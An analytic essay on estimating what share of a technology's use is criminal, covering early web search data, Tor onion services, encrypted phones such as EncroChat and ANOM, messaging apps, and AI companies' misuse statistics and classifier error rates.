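Counts of pictures show what people have posted, but not how much other people want it. Search engines' records of what users typed gave researchers a better way to follow the mix of uses as the web grew.

In September 1995 Harold Thimbleby, a professor of computing at Middlesex University, gave the first widely reported figure of this kind, and it was nearly as alarming as Rimm's. He told a British science festival that 47% of the 11,000 most repeated searches on one engine were pornographic. Connor (1995), in *Pornography most popular subject for Internet searches*, quotes him calling most of the internet "a heavily used red-light district". Thimbleby warned that the number was subjective. For example, he had counted searches for "hardcore" but not for "gay" or "lesbian".

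A list of the most repeated searches will exaggerate the share of any interest that many people have in common and describe in the same few words. Finkelstein (1995), replying on Usenet to a news report of the speech, argued that a subject has to appeal to almost everyone to reach the top of such a list, and that sex does. Wording also matters, because thousands of people looking for pornography will type "sex" or "nude", while thousands looking for a relative, a hotel or a spare part will nearly all type something different.

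Suppose a search engine receives 1,000 searches. People type four sexual phrases 40 times each, and four other phrases, such as "weather" and "maps", 40 times each. The remaining 680 searches are all different, and none is sexual. Sexual phrases then make up half of the eight repeated phrases but only 16% of all searches.

Real searches show the same pattern. *Sexual Information Seeking on Web Search Engines* (Spink, Koricich and colleagues, 2004) cites research finding that about a quarter of the 63 most common search terms on the search engine Excite were sexual, though sexual searches were a small proportion of the total.

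To avoid the problem, researchers took random samples of about 2,400 to 2,500 Excite queries from September 1997, December 1999 and May 2001, and sorted them by topic.

| Topic of query | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and pornography | 16.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Entertainment or recreation | 19.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Commerce, travel, employment or economy | 13.3% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| People, places or things | 6.7% | 20.3% | 19.7% |

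With samples this size, chance could move the figures for sex by one to one and a half percentage points in either direction. The fall between 1997 and 1999 is much too large to be chance, but the small rise by 2001 may well be. Searches for entertainment fell even further than searches for sex, so searching in general shifted from amusement towards shopping, work and looking people up.

Thimbleby had thought this might happen. In the speech where he described a red-light district, he also said that pornography might "slip into its statistically appropriate place" once the internet had more interesting material. Hoffman argued this more confidently in her *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*, written in 1998 for a court challenge to a later law. She said that sexually explicit sites were surely shrinking rapidly as a percentage of all sites. She gave no measurements of that percentage,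 but the Excite figures suggest she was right that it was falling.

The evidence for a further fall is weaker. Spink, Partridge and Jansen (2006), in *Sexual and pornographic Web searching*, reviewed studies of search records from 1997 to 2005 and concluded that sexual queries had dropped below 4%. But these studies cover different search engines and define sexual queries differently. For 2001, one study put the sexual share of queries on AlltheWeb, an engine used mostly by Europeans, at 10.8%. Spink, Koricich and colleagues, who counted only queries with explicitly sexual words and excluded medical questions, put it at 4.5%. If the choice of method can more than halve the share on one engine in one year, the drop from 8.5% on Excite to under 4% elsewhere could be largely due to differences in method.

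### What happened to the amount

The number of sexual searches may have grown even as their share fell. Their share on Excite roughly halved from 1997 to 2001, so their number rose if total searches more than doubled. Hoffman reported in 1998 that the number of computers connected to the internet was growing by 40% to 50% a year. If searching grew by 40% a year, there were about 3.4 times as many searches in May 2001 as in 1997, and about 70% more sexual ones.

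Searches are also an imperfect guide to what people look at. Someone who has found a pornographic site can return to it without a search engine, so the share of sexual searches could fall even if people viewed as much pornography as before. Spink, Koricich and colleagues also note earlier findings that people searching for sexual material had longer sessions and viewed more pages than other searchers. Pornography's share of pages viewed was therefore probably higher than its share of searches.

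Hardly any of this use was illegal. Even Grassley told the Senate that not all of the pictures were illegal. Spink, Koricich and colleagues made one of the few early counts that come close to measuring a crime. In their samples from 2001, 9 of 6,000 queries (0.15%) on AlltheWeb and 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) on AltaVista, an engine used mostly by Americans, were explicit requests for child pornography. These shares rest on only 19 queries and are probably too low, because the researchers left out ambiguous words such as "teen".

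A figure of 0.2% is tiny beside 83.5%, but it represents requests for images of child abuse, which are much worse than what the larger figure describes. On a search engine that handled ten million queries a day, 0.2% would mean 20,000 such requests daily.

### The crimes that the debate of 1995 missed

Some of the fears of 1995 were well founded. Time quoted Ernie Allen, the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, who knew of 10 or 12 fairly prominent cases in the previous year in which someone had lured a child online. His organisation now receives reports of tens of millions of suspected incidents a year. The two counts aren't comparable, but people were right to worry in 1995 that abusers would use the internet to reach children and exchange images. Thimbleby also mentioned computer viruses.

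Fraud was largely missing from the debate. Neither Grassley's speech nor the Time article discusses it. Grassley did promise a bill against organised crime's use of computers, but the only example he gave was illegal pornography.

The FBI began collecting complaints of online fraud in 2000, through what is now its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre's annual reports put victims' losses at $17.8 million for 2001, $1.07 billion for 2015 and $16.6 billion for 2024, about 930 times the 2001 total.

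Part of that growth comes from changes in reporting. The 2001 total covers only the roughly 17,000 complaints that the centre passed on to the police, while the 2024 total covers all of the nearly 860,000 it received. Few people had heard of the centre in its first years, and it has since widened its scope beyond fraud. Prices have also risen by more than three quarters. But better reporting can hardly explain all of the growth. Even if the centre had heard about only 1% of losses in 2001 and all of them in 2024, losses would still have grown about ninefold.

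The number of possible victims grew much more slowly. According to Hoffman's declaration, at least 70 million Americans had used the web by 1998, so the number cannot have grown fivefold by 2024. Losses per user have therefore almost certainly increased, so ordinary users did not dilute fraud as they diluted pornography.

The reason is probably that fraudsters need victims, and the shoppers and travellers who reduced the sexual share of searches gave them many more. In 2001 the most common complaint to the FBI's centre was about online auctions, where buyers paid for goods that never arrived or were not as described. In 2024 the most expensive kind of fraud was fake investments, which cost victims more than $6.5 billion. Even a perfect count of pornography in June 1995, three months before the auction site eBay opened, could not have revealed either kind of fraud.

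## Anonymity networks and encrypted messaging: do tools built to hide people stay criminal?

In December 2014 Gareth Owen, a computer scientist at the University of Portsmouth, told a hackers' congress in Hamburg that child abuse sites drew more than 80% of the requests he had recorded for onion sites, which people can reach only through Tor. The talk reminded Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's developers, of the fuss over Rimm's pornography figure. In *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*, he warned that people were again mistaking a share of one thing for a share of another.

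Owen's figure and two others about crime on Tor can all be right, though they seem to conflict, because each has a different denominator. *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015) gives Owen's figure in full. *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet* (Moore and Rid, 2016) classed 57% of onion sites as illicit. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) concluded that only about 6.7% of Tor users are likely to misuse it on an average day.

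| | What they counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Rid | Illicit onion sites | Onion sites they could classify | 57% |
| Owen and Savage | Requests for child abuse sites | Requests for onion sites they could classify | Over 80% |
| Jardine and colleagues | People who connected to any onion service | All Tor users that day | 6.7% |

### Counting sites

Moore and Rid's program started from the lists of two search engines, followed links between sites and collected up to 100 pages from each site. Moore sorted 600 documents by hand, and an algorithm trained on his choices sorted the rest. According to Motherboard's *Study Claims Dark Web Sites Are Most Commonly Used for Crime*, they found 5,205 live sites in five weeks but could classify only 2,723. Pages that were blank or had fewer than 50 words went into a category called "none". Of the classified sites, 1,547 (57%)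 were illicit.

Europol's *IOCTA 2016* cites the same research for its statement that "almost 30%" of onion services relate to illicit activity. Europol seems to have divided the 1,547 illicit sites by all 5,205 live sites. Neither percentage is wrong, but nobody knows what was on the other 2,482 sites. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them was illicit, to 77%, if all of them were.

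A Tor Project spokesperson told Motherboard that Moore and Rid's conclusions about the value of onion services went beyond their results. She had a point, because a count of sites gives a newspaper's page for anonymous tips the same weight as a fake shop that nobody visits.

### Counting requests

Before Tor can connect someone to an onion site, it has to look up how to reach the site. About 3,000 relays shared the directory at the time, and each site's entry moved to different relays every day. Owen and Savage ran 40 relays for six months and counted the lookups they received. They saw only a small part of the directory on any one day, but over six months they saw every site that lasted. Towards the end, they spent a month downloading text from the sites that were still open and sorted them by hand. Only 2% were abuse sites, but they received over 80% of the lookups. The average abuse site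 therefore received nearly 200 times as many lookups as the average site of other kinds.

Tor temporarily stores the information it needs to reach a site, so one lookup can cover many visits. Mathewson explains that someone who spends hours at one site makes about one lookup, while someone who spends a second at each of 100 sites makes about 100. If ten people each look at 50 abuse sites in a day and 100 people each use one chat site, the ten are 9% of the people but make 83% of the lookups. Unreliable sites raise the count further, since older versions of Tor repeated the lookup when a site didn't respond.

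Many lookups were automated. Four addresses in the study together received nearly two million requests a day from computers infected with malicious software called Sefnit, which were looking for control servers that no longer existed. By comparison, one abuse site received about 168,000 requests a day, and the drug market Silk Road, which had reopened after the FBI's raid, received about 8,000. SC Media's *Tor creators debate research saying 80 percent of dark web traffic* reports that infected computers made most of the requests and that abuse sites received 83% of the rest. Owen and Savage's 83% figure therefore already excludes the largest known source of automated traffic.

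Owen and Savage had not excluded requests from police software that scans abuse sites for evidence, but they thought these would hardly matter because a scanner normally needs only one lookup per site per day. Fabio Pietrosanti, who helped run a gateway to onion sites, disagreed in a comment under the Tor Project's *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. He suggested that agencies in perhaps 25 countries were scanning such sites day and night. But to produce all 168,000 daily requests for that one abuse site, each of the 25 would have had to make a lookup every 13 seconds. A badly written scanner could do that, though it is hard to believe that all of them did. Owen was more cautious than many who quoted him. Asked how many of the requests came from people, he said, "We simply don't know," according to IT Pro's *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*.

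In the Tor Project's statement, Roger Dingledine, another of Tor's developers, also pointed out that most onion sites had closed before Owen and Savage classified them, so the 80% covers only lookups of sites that survived. Suppose abuse sites and other sites each received 1,000 lookups. If all the abuse sites survived, but 900 of the other lookups went to sites that closed before they could be classified, the researchers would count 1,000 lookups against 100 and report that abuse sites received 91% of lookups instead of 50%. Owen and Savage defended their timing by arguing that classifying sites throughout the six months would have given too much weight to sites that existed for only a day or two.

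Dingledine also pointed out that onion services carried only 1.5% of Tor's traffic. This figure can't be multiplied by the 80% to conclude that 1.2% of Tor's traffic goes to abuse sites, because the 80% is a share of lookups and the 1.5% is a share of data. Time's critics made the same mistake in 1995. A worse mistake, in the opposite direction, was the claim that 80% of all Tor traffic was child abuse material, which Dingledine found Iranian users of Tor discussing.

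### An experiment with fake sites

*Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi, 2026) describes a way to separate human visitors from software. In March 2025 the researchers set up 32 fake onion sites covering eight themes in four languages. Seven of the themes were criminal, including drugs, firearms and child abuse, and the eighth was an unspecified forum. None of the sites contained anything illegal. Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites, showed links to them at random in its results, with a neutral description. The researchers also posted links on two websites where anyone can publish text. Visitors had to solve a puzzle meant to stop software before they could see a site's theme and try to log in.

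The sites received 219,173 visits, but only 7.8% led to a solved puzzle. Some people may have given up at the puzzle, so fewer than 92% of the visits may have been automated. Links on the two text-sharing websites brought about 27,000 visits but only two solved puzzles, so nearly all of those visits must have been automated. Counting each visit to an onion site as a person could therefore overstate the number of people by a factor of ten or more.

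Yet the people who got through were disproportionately interested in abuse. The abuse-themed sites drew 38% of the 6,648 attempts to log in or register, compared with 20% for the violence-themed sites and 3% for drugs. This supports Owen and Savage's finding that abuse sites attract a lot of human interest, but it can't confirm their figure of 80%. Paju and colleagues counted attempts rather than people, and the abuse-themed sites had more attempts than solved puzzles, so some people must have tried more than once. Visitors also had almost nothing lawful to choose from. Nearly all the human visitors came from Ahmia, which blocks searches for abuse material, and experienced offenders may look elsewhere. The figure for drugs may be low because regular buyers already know where the markets are and don't need Ahmia.

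### Counting people

Jardine and colleagues observed Tor for most of 2019. One of those colleagues, Owenson, had published the earlier study under the name Owen, so the same person contributed to both the 80% and the 6.7% figures. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner defends treating every connection to an onion service as likely misuse. He accepts that some onion sites do no harm but says it would be "willfully naïve" to deny that most visits go to harmful content.

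The estimate could be too high because it includes people who read the news on an onion site, or too low because it leaves out offenders who use Tor to defraud someone on the ordinary web. It is also a daily figure, so it can understate the share of users who ever visit an onion service. If every Tor user visited one on one day in fifteen, the average daily figure would be only 6.7%.

In politically free countries, 7.8% of daily Tor users visited onion services, compared with 4.8% in unfree ones. Lindner explains that people in countries such as Iran, Russia and China mostly use Tor to reach ordinary websites. Suppose a free country has 1,000 Tor users a day, of whom 78 visit onion services. If another 625 people started using Tor to get round censorship, the share would fall to 4.8%, even though the same 78 people still visited onion services. The difference between free and unfree countries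 is therefore probably due to dilution, across countries rather than over time. This also means that blocking Tor would cut off more lawful use in an unfree country than in a free one.

### Why later surveys do not show a trend

In order of publication, some of the site counts seem to show crime on onion services shrinking and then partly recovering. Moore and Rid put the criminal share at 57%. Loeb (2016) reports another survey that year, in which 48% of sites broke American or British law. *The Devil Behind the Mirror* (2024) placed 2,564 of 18,014 onion sites, or 14%, in illegal categories. A survey published in 2025, with data up to April 2022, found 38%.

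These surveys looked for different things in different places. The 14% comes from research on cryptocurrency abuse that used strict rules for matching sites to known types of crime. Nearly half of the illegal sites it found were investment scams and only 18 sold drugs, whereas drugs were the largest category in Owen and Savage's survey. It is much more likely that the strict rules missed drug sites than that all but 18 had closed.

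The criminal share of sites depends heavily on whether copies are counted. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, reached 24,911 sites and found that 83% were mirrors, meaning copies or near copies of other sites. Criminal categories made up 38% of the unique sites but 74% of all sites. Most of the extra sites were copies of pages selling stolen credit cards and forged documents, which numbered 866 without copies and nearly 15,000 with them. Some copies belong to the original owner, who wants a spare address in case the first one fails. Others may have been made by thieves to steal payments from a shop's customers, which would explain why more than 1,400 of the mirrors had a different bitcoin address from the original.

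Even the 38% depends on debatable choices. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues chose their starting points by searching for words common on criminal forums, so their sample probably overrepresents criminal sites. They also counted "locked" sites as criminal, a category that includes login pages and sites the authorities had closed. Without these sites, the share falls to 33%. But they counted no pornography sites as criminal, although they found that at least 165 appeared to offer child abuse material.

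The best evidence of a trend comes from applying the same method every year. For *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, Juha Nurmi and colleagues took 10,000 Tor onion addresses from each year from 2018 to 2023, removed duplicates and checked the text in three ways, including reading a sample of 1,000 sites from each year. The share of unique sites that shared abuse material stayed at about a fifth throughout the period.

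Comparisons with earlier years are much weaker. A 2013 survey found abuse material on 17.6% of 1,171 onion services, close to the later figure of a fifth, but Owen and Savage found only 2% about a year after that survey. One reason for their low figure is that they classed doubtful sites as legal pornography because they weren't willing to download images to check.

Nurmi and colleagues also found that 11.1% of 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, or more than 12 million, sought abuse material, though one person can account for many sessions. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Tor backgrounder* gives absolute numbers instead of a share. Since 2017 the centre has identified 44,336 onion services that directly hosted such material, along with nearly 2.9 million images and videos. These totals grow as the centre keeps looking, so they can't show whether the amount of material is rising,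 but they do show that a small share of Tor's users can do a great deal of harm.

### Phones sold to criminals

Governments have worried about criminals sending secret messages since long before smartphones. In the 1990s, the US promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unscramble encrypted calls. Some of the worst fears came true in a small market for "cryptophones", modified phones sold mainly for secret messaging. EncroChat, the best-known of these services, charged about €1,000 per device, according to The Record. Its makers said it was for celebrities who needed more privacy, while the police said the vast majority of its customers were criminals.

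French officers traced EncroChat's servers to a data centre in Roubaix, copied them, and in April 2020 installed software that bypassed the phones' encryption. Within a month they had 70 million messages from more than 32,000 phones in 121 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Secrecy around EncroChat cryptophone hack breaches French constitution court hears*. Police had previously had only suspicions about EncroChat, and the messages gave them a rare opportunity to measure the misuse of an encrypted service.

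Even so, published figures for the criminal share of EncroChat use vary widely. German courts have cited a French count of 380 phones used in France, of which investigators judged 242, or 64%, to be certainly criminal. The rest were inactive or not yet assessed, so the share among active phones could have been anywhere from 64% to 100%. The share based on arrests is much lower. In 2023, Computer Weekly's *Three years on EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6500 arrests and seizures* reported 6,500 arrests, and *EncroChat*, a chronology of the court cases, puts the number of users at over 66,000. Even if everyone arrested was a user, that is only about 10% of users. This is a lower bound, because police can arrest only the people they identify and find.

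Computer Weekly reports that defence lawyers in seven countries said secrecy about the EncroChat hack had made fair trials impossible, which police and prosecutors dispute. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check how the police decided who was a criminal. Court victories for the police don't settle whether they decided correctly. The British tribunal that ruled for the National Crime Agency was deciding whether the agency had obtained the right warrants, and did not need to work out what fraction of EncroChat's customers were criminals.

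Still, most EncroChat customers probably weren't innocent. By 2020 anyone could get end-to-end encryption free from WhatsApp or Signal, so people who paid €1,000 for EncroChat presumably wanted something more. Some may have been celebrities, but drug wholesalers had a stronger reason to pay. Pagers became cheap enough for parents and teenagers, but EncroChat's high price kept ordinary people away.

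Sky ECC was a larger service of the same kind, with about 120,000 users. French, Belgian and Dutch police broke into it too, and in March 2021 the United States charged its chief executive, Jean-François Eap, with helping drug traffickers. He denied building it for criminals.

The FBI then went further than hacking and secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM. An informant who had sold encrypted phones to criminals offered ANOM phones to distributors he already knew, and the FBI received a copy of every message. When police revealed the operation in June 2021, they said ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 phones to over 300 criminal groups, and they announced more than 800 arrests. ANOM's users were overwhelmingly criminals because its sellers sought them out. The high share of misuse on ANOM therefore doesn't show how people use encrypted phones that anyone can buy.

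### Where the customers went

Some offenders bought another cryptophone. According to the FBI, ANOM had about 3,000 active users before the American charges against Sky ECC's chief executive, and about 9,000 by the time it closed three months later. This is displacement, as when some drug buyers moved from bitcoin to Monero, except that the police were secretly running ANOM.

But even if all 6,000 people who joined ANOM came from Sky ECC, they were only 5% of its users. Most of the others must have gone elsewhere or stopped using such phones. When police took down another service, Ghost, in September 2024, Europol said the market had splintered, with criminals turning to smaller or custom-built tools and to popular messaging apps.

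If criminals moved to popular apps, any measure of misuse share would barely change. WhatsApp has more than two billion users. If all 120,000 of Sky ECC's users had switched to it and every one of them had been a criminal, they would have added about 0.006 percentage points to the criminal share of its users. The public might hear that a heavily criminal service had closed and that a popular one remained almost entirely lawful, while the same people carried on the same trade. The police would also have lost a good source of evidence, because buying a €1,000 phone was a reason to suspect someone.

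### WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram

WhatsApp and Signal can't read their users' messages, so no one can directly measure what share of those messages is criminal. Hacking every phone would reveal them, as it did with EncroChat, but nobody would accept that for billions of people who aren't suspected of a crime. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, and each kind leaves something out.

American courts' yearly wiretap reports include how often police encountered encryption. State investigators reported it in 41 wiretaps in 2013 and 343 in 2019, and they couldn't read the messages in 334 of the 2019 cases. The increase shows that more suspects were using encryption, but so were people in general. The reports cover how many suspects use encryption, not how many of its users are offenders, so they can lead readers to repeat the mistake behind the Tennessee pager bill.

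Another source is reports from users, since anyone who receives a message can show it to the company. A woman who has lost her savings to a fraudster on WhatsApp has good reason to report him, while two men exchanging abuse images have no reason to report each other. A company that relies on such reports will therefore learn far more about fraud and harassment than about crimes in which everyone in the conversation is willing. Signal collects so little other information that it can hardly learn about such crimes in other ways.

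Companies can also inspect whatever they leave unencrypted, such as profile pictures and group names. This is one reason WhatsApp still made about 1.4 million reports in 2023 to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child exploitation. Facebook made about 17.8 million that year, when most of its private messages were not yet end-to-end encrypted. These figures are not a reliable comparison of how much abuse occurred on each service, because Facebook could search the messages themselves and WhatsApp couldn't.

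Meta began encrypting Facebook's private messages by default in December 2023, so we can compare reports from before and after the change. Meta accounted for nearly all of the fall in reported incidents in 2024. If abuse itself had declined, we would expect other companies' reports to fall too, but their combined total barely changed, so most of the drop probably came from Meta detecting less abuse. A service's recorded misuse could therefore fall in a year when its actual misuse rose. We can't tell from this comparison how much abuse continued on Meta's services, or whether offenders moved to them because of the encryption.

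Telegram differs from the other two, though people often group them together. Its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could examine them. After French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, he wrote that 99.999% of users had nothing to do with crime. With almost a billion users, that would leave fewer than 10,000 who did. Yet Telegram says it blocked more than 15 million groups and channels that year, so those users would have had to run more than 1,500 each on average.

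Some of those groups presumably broke Telegram's rules without breaking the law, and software can create groups in bulk. Even so, Durov's figure is almost certainly too low, like the pager industry's claim that drug dealers were 0.1% of its market. He may still be right that offenders are a small minority, since even a hundred times his figure would be only 0.1% of users.

### Small criminal parts of large lawful technologies

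A small part of both Tor and encrypted messaging stayed heavily criminal, while most people used the rest lawfully. Suppose a million people send encrypted messages. Ten thousand of them use cryptophones, and 80% of these are offenders. The other 990,000 use free apps, and 1% of them are offenders.

| | Users | Offenders | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptophones | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Free apps | 990,000 | 9,900 | 1% |
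| All | 1,000,000 | 17,900 | 1.8% |

A study of cryptophones alone would put the misuse rate of encrypted messaging at more than 40 times its true level. It would also miss most offenders, because more of them use the free apps.

Selection by need can explain why the small part stays criminal. Offenders usually become a smaller share of users as people with milder needs join. But people who get enough privacy from a free app have no reason to pay for a cryptophone, however long it stays on sale. Likewise, someone can use Tor to read a blocked newspaper without ever needing to visit an onion site. So the first view, that early criminal use shows what a technology is good for, may be right about a specialised product even if the second view is right about the technology as a whole.

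Moore and Rid drew a similar distinction in their policy argument, writing that any line between liberal and illiberal uses of encryption "runs right through Tor", at the point where ordinary browsing ends and onion services begin. A reader of the Tor Project's blog asked Dingledine why the project didn't scrap onion services, since they made up so little of Tor's traffic and attracted so much bad publicity. He replied that the developers considered it from time to time, but that onion services were still at an early stage and deserved a fair chance. Mathewson said that many early adopters had been people facing extreme risks, because the system was too awkward for anyone else. He hoped to make it useful for ordinary blogs and news reading.

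Both men were in effect predicting that lawful use would dilute criminal use. Nurmi and colleagues' counts give them little support, since abuse material was still on about a fifth of onion sites nine years later. But counting sites is a poor test of the prediction, because a site like Facebook's counts only once however many people use it. A better test would be to repeat Owen and Savage's count of lookups and see whether lawful sites now receive a larger share. However, as Owenson, Cortes and Lewman explain in *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, a newer version of Tor's protocol prevents relays from learning which onion sites people are looking up.

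## What measurements of AI misuse count

AI companies are well placed to measure misuse because they can usually read what people type into their chatbots, whereas Signal can't read its users' messages. But AI companies mostly publish counts of the accounts they have closed or descriptions of cases they have selected, and neither shows what share of use is misuse.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Earlier figures are in the January 2026 and August 2025 editions and in a predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

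| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but misuse may have risen much less. Anthropic can ban people for what they do with Claude, but also for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country where it isn't offered. A programmer in such a country who asks Claude to repair a bakery's website may add to the total. These other grounds can't explain the jump by themselves, because the January edition already listed them.

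A ban also closes only one account, and one person can have thousands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes offenders who use software to register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and move from one account to the next. A spammer needs about 50 accounts a year if Anthropic takes a week to catch each one, and 365 if it takes a day. Faster enforcement can therefore multiply the number of bans even when the spammer sends no more spam.

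Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which suggests that Anthropic's detection made more mistakes in 2026, though its reviewers may also have become more lenient. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so we can't tell from the 42,000 successful appeals how many bans were mistaken.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts alongside these figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 11.4 million is a large or small share of the total.

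### Cases in threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, which describe people they have caught misusing AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, from September 2026, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from fraud to weapons development.

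These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but not of how common it is, because the companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A misuse profile based on these reports would greatly overstate the share of spying and understate the share of fake reviews.

Even a larger set of cases has this problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it had enough information about to identify the methods used. It banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone. Anthropic concluded, among other things, that attackers now use AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. That may well be right, but the way the accounts were chosen could exaggerate the pattern, because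 someone who spends weeks inside a victim's network leaves more evidence than someone who asks for one phishing email and never returns.

The cases a company finds depend partly on who tips it off. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists leads from the company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. According to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp. Without that lead, OpenAI might have missed the network.

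A case can also be almost any size. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) consists of a single ChatGPT account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. Its owner used it to edit status reports about a campaign against critics of the government. The campaign adds only one to a count of banned accounts, though it seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

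Offenders can also misuse AI through lawful customers' accounts. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole several companies' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of misuse by account would have attributed those attacks to the company whose key was stolen.

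The harm is even harder to measure. OpenAI describes a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. They seemed to be taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Fraudsters have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses, so their status reports may be inflated.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. Taken at face value, this means that at least a quarter of scam-related use was misuse, but it doesn't measure how much of all ChatGPT use was misuse. The estimate probably also overstates the ratio of good to bad uses, because a request to check whether a message is a scam is easier to recognise than a scammer's request for a polite translation into Indonesian.

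### Sorting conversations by software

A company could estimate the misuse share by sorting a random sample of conversations. Millions of people use these services, so software has to do most of the sorting.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic measures how people use its models. A model summarises the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and the model gives each group a title, so staff can see what people are doing without reading what they wrote. When the researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right broad category. They then ran it on a million real conversations with Claude, more than 10% of which were about building websites and apps.

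The million conversations came from individuals with free or Pro accounts. The sample excluded companies and anyone connecting their own software to Claude through the API, the usual way to automate a large operation. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio detects patterns across many conversations and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The rarest cases may do most of the harm, as with ransomware among early bitcoin payments.

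Anthropic also has classifiers, programs that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. They had a model score how worrying each conversation was, then compared the scores with the flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for CV advice, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had also missed many conversations, flagging 60% of a group that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence and 31% of a group that involved unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

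The researchers treated the model's scores as correct. If the model and the classifiers miss the same kind of misuse, comparing them won't reveal it.

Studies of ordinary use are of little help in measuring misuse. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1.5 million conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. These are topics rather than purposes, so a letter to a landlord and a letter from a fake lawyer would both count as writing. The sample also excluded banned accounts and deleted conversations, which was reasonable in a study of ordinary customers but removed many of the people most likely to be offenders.

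The study is more useful for its estimates of total messages, the denominator in a misuse rate. Consumers sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. If the share of messages involving misuse stayed the same, the number of those messages grew nearly sixfold. Even if only one message in 10,000 involved misuse, consumers were sending more than 260,000 such messages a day by June 2025.

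### When most flagged conversations are innocent

Software that screens for rare misuse blocks mostly lawful uses, and its errors also distort estimates of the misuse share. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) are misuse. A classifier with 90% sensitivity catches 900 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
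|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 900 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The classifier classifies about 99% of conversations correctly, but only about 8% of those it flags are misuse. It flags 1.1% of all conversations, and a newspaper that reported this as the share of misuse would overstate misuse by a factor of eleven.

Trends are just as easy to get wrong. If misuse doubles to 0.2%, the flagged share rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%. If misuse stays the same but engineers halve the false-positive rate, a company could report that the flagged share fell by nearly half, to 0.59%.

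In principle, anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. If s is the true misuse share, a the sensitivity and b the false-positive rate, the flagged share f is

f = a × s + b × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (f − b) / (a − b)

With the numbers above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which equals the true 0.1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. An analyst who believed the rate was 1.1% instead of 1% would get a negative misuse share.

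People can check the flagged conversations by hand and would quickly find that 92% of them were innocent. Misuse that the classifier missed is much harder to find. In this example, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations are missed cases, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Most customers would also prefer that reviewers not read their conversations.

### Public collections of chats

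Outside researchers usually study conversations from public datasets, whose users are often unusual. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, mostly from a website where visitors compare AI models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses the 777,453 conversations in English and describes them as evaluation sessions that start with an unusual number of hostile and explicit prompts. Many visitors wanted to find out what the models would refuse, so a high rate of alarming requests in this dataset partly reflects curiosity.

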